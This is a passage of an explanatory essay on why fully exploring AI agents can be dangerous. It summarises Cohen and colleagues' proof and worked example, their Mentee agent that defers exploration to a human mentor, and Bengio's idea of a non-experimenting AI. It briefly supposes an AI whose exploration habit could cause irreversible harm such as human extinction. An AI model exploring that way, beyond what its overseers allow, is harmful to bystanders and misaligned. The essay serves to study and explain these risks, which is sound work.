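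One of the three mathematicians wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. A sensible agent makes the same choice, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. Their agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or try another action that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but may never start giving 1. The agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, one try raises its expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the other action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it never will. Another try would then lower its expected score to less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying and accepts that it might be wrong.

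A superintelligence would probably stop exploring too. The proof applies to agents that are sure to do well in every world a computer could describe. Nobody needs such an agent, and the proof doesn't cover one that can dismiss some worlds as too unlikely. It doesn't directly cover a knowledge-seeking agent either, since that agent doesn't pursue a reward supplied by the world. The theorem also sets no time limit for the disaster, which might take longer than the lifetime of the universe. But it does show that more exploration isn't always better. In most research on reinforcement learning, the agent can recover from any mistake, as a player can restart a game. Humanity can't recover from extinction, so an AI that learned to explore where every mistake was reversible could have learned a very dangerous habit.

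In a forum discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of its authors gives blunt advice: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." In the paper, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploring to a mentor, who could be a human. When Mentee expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action, and it learns from the result. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan, because many such plans are so complicated that no human would ever happen to carry them out.

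This protects bystanders only as far as the mentor can be trusted, and only while the AI is exploring. Mentee still uses what it has learned to pursue reward, so its designers would have to make sure the reward was worth pursuing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has described a different kind of AI that would try to model the world as well as possible without running experiments to learn more. It would seek the truth, as Musk wants, but be much less curious. It would have no use for a control group, though people would have to run any new experiments themselves.
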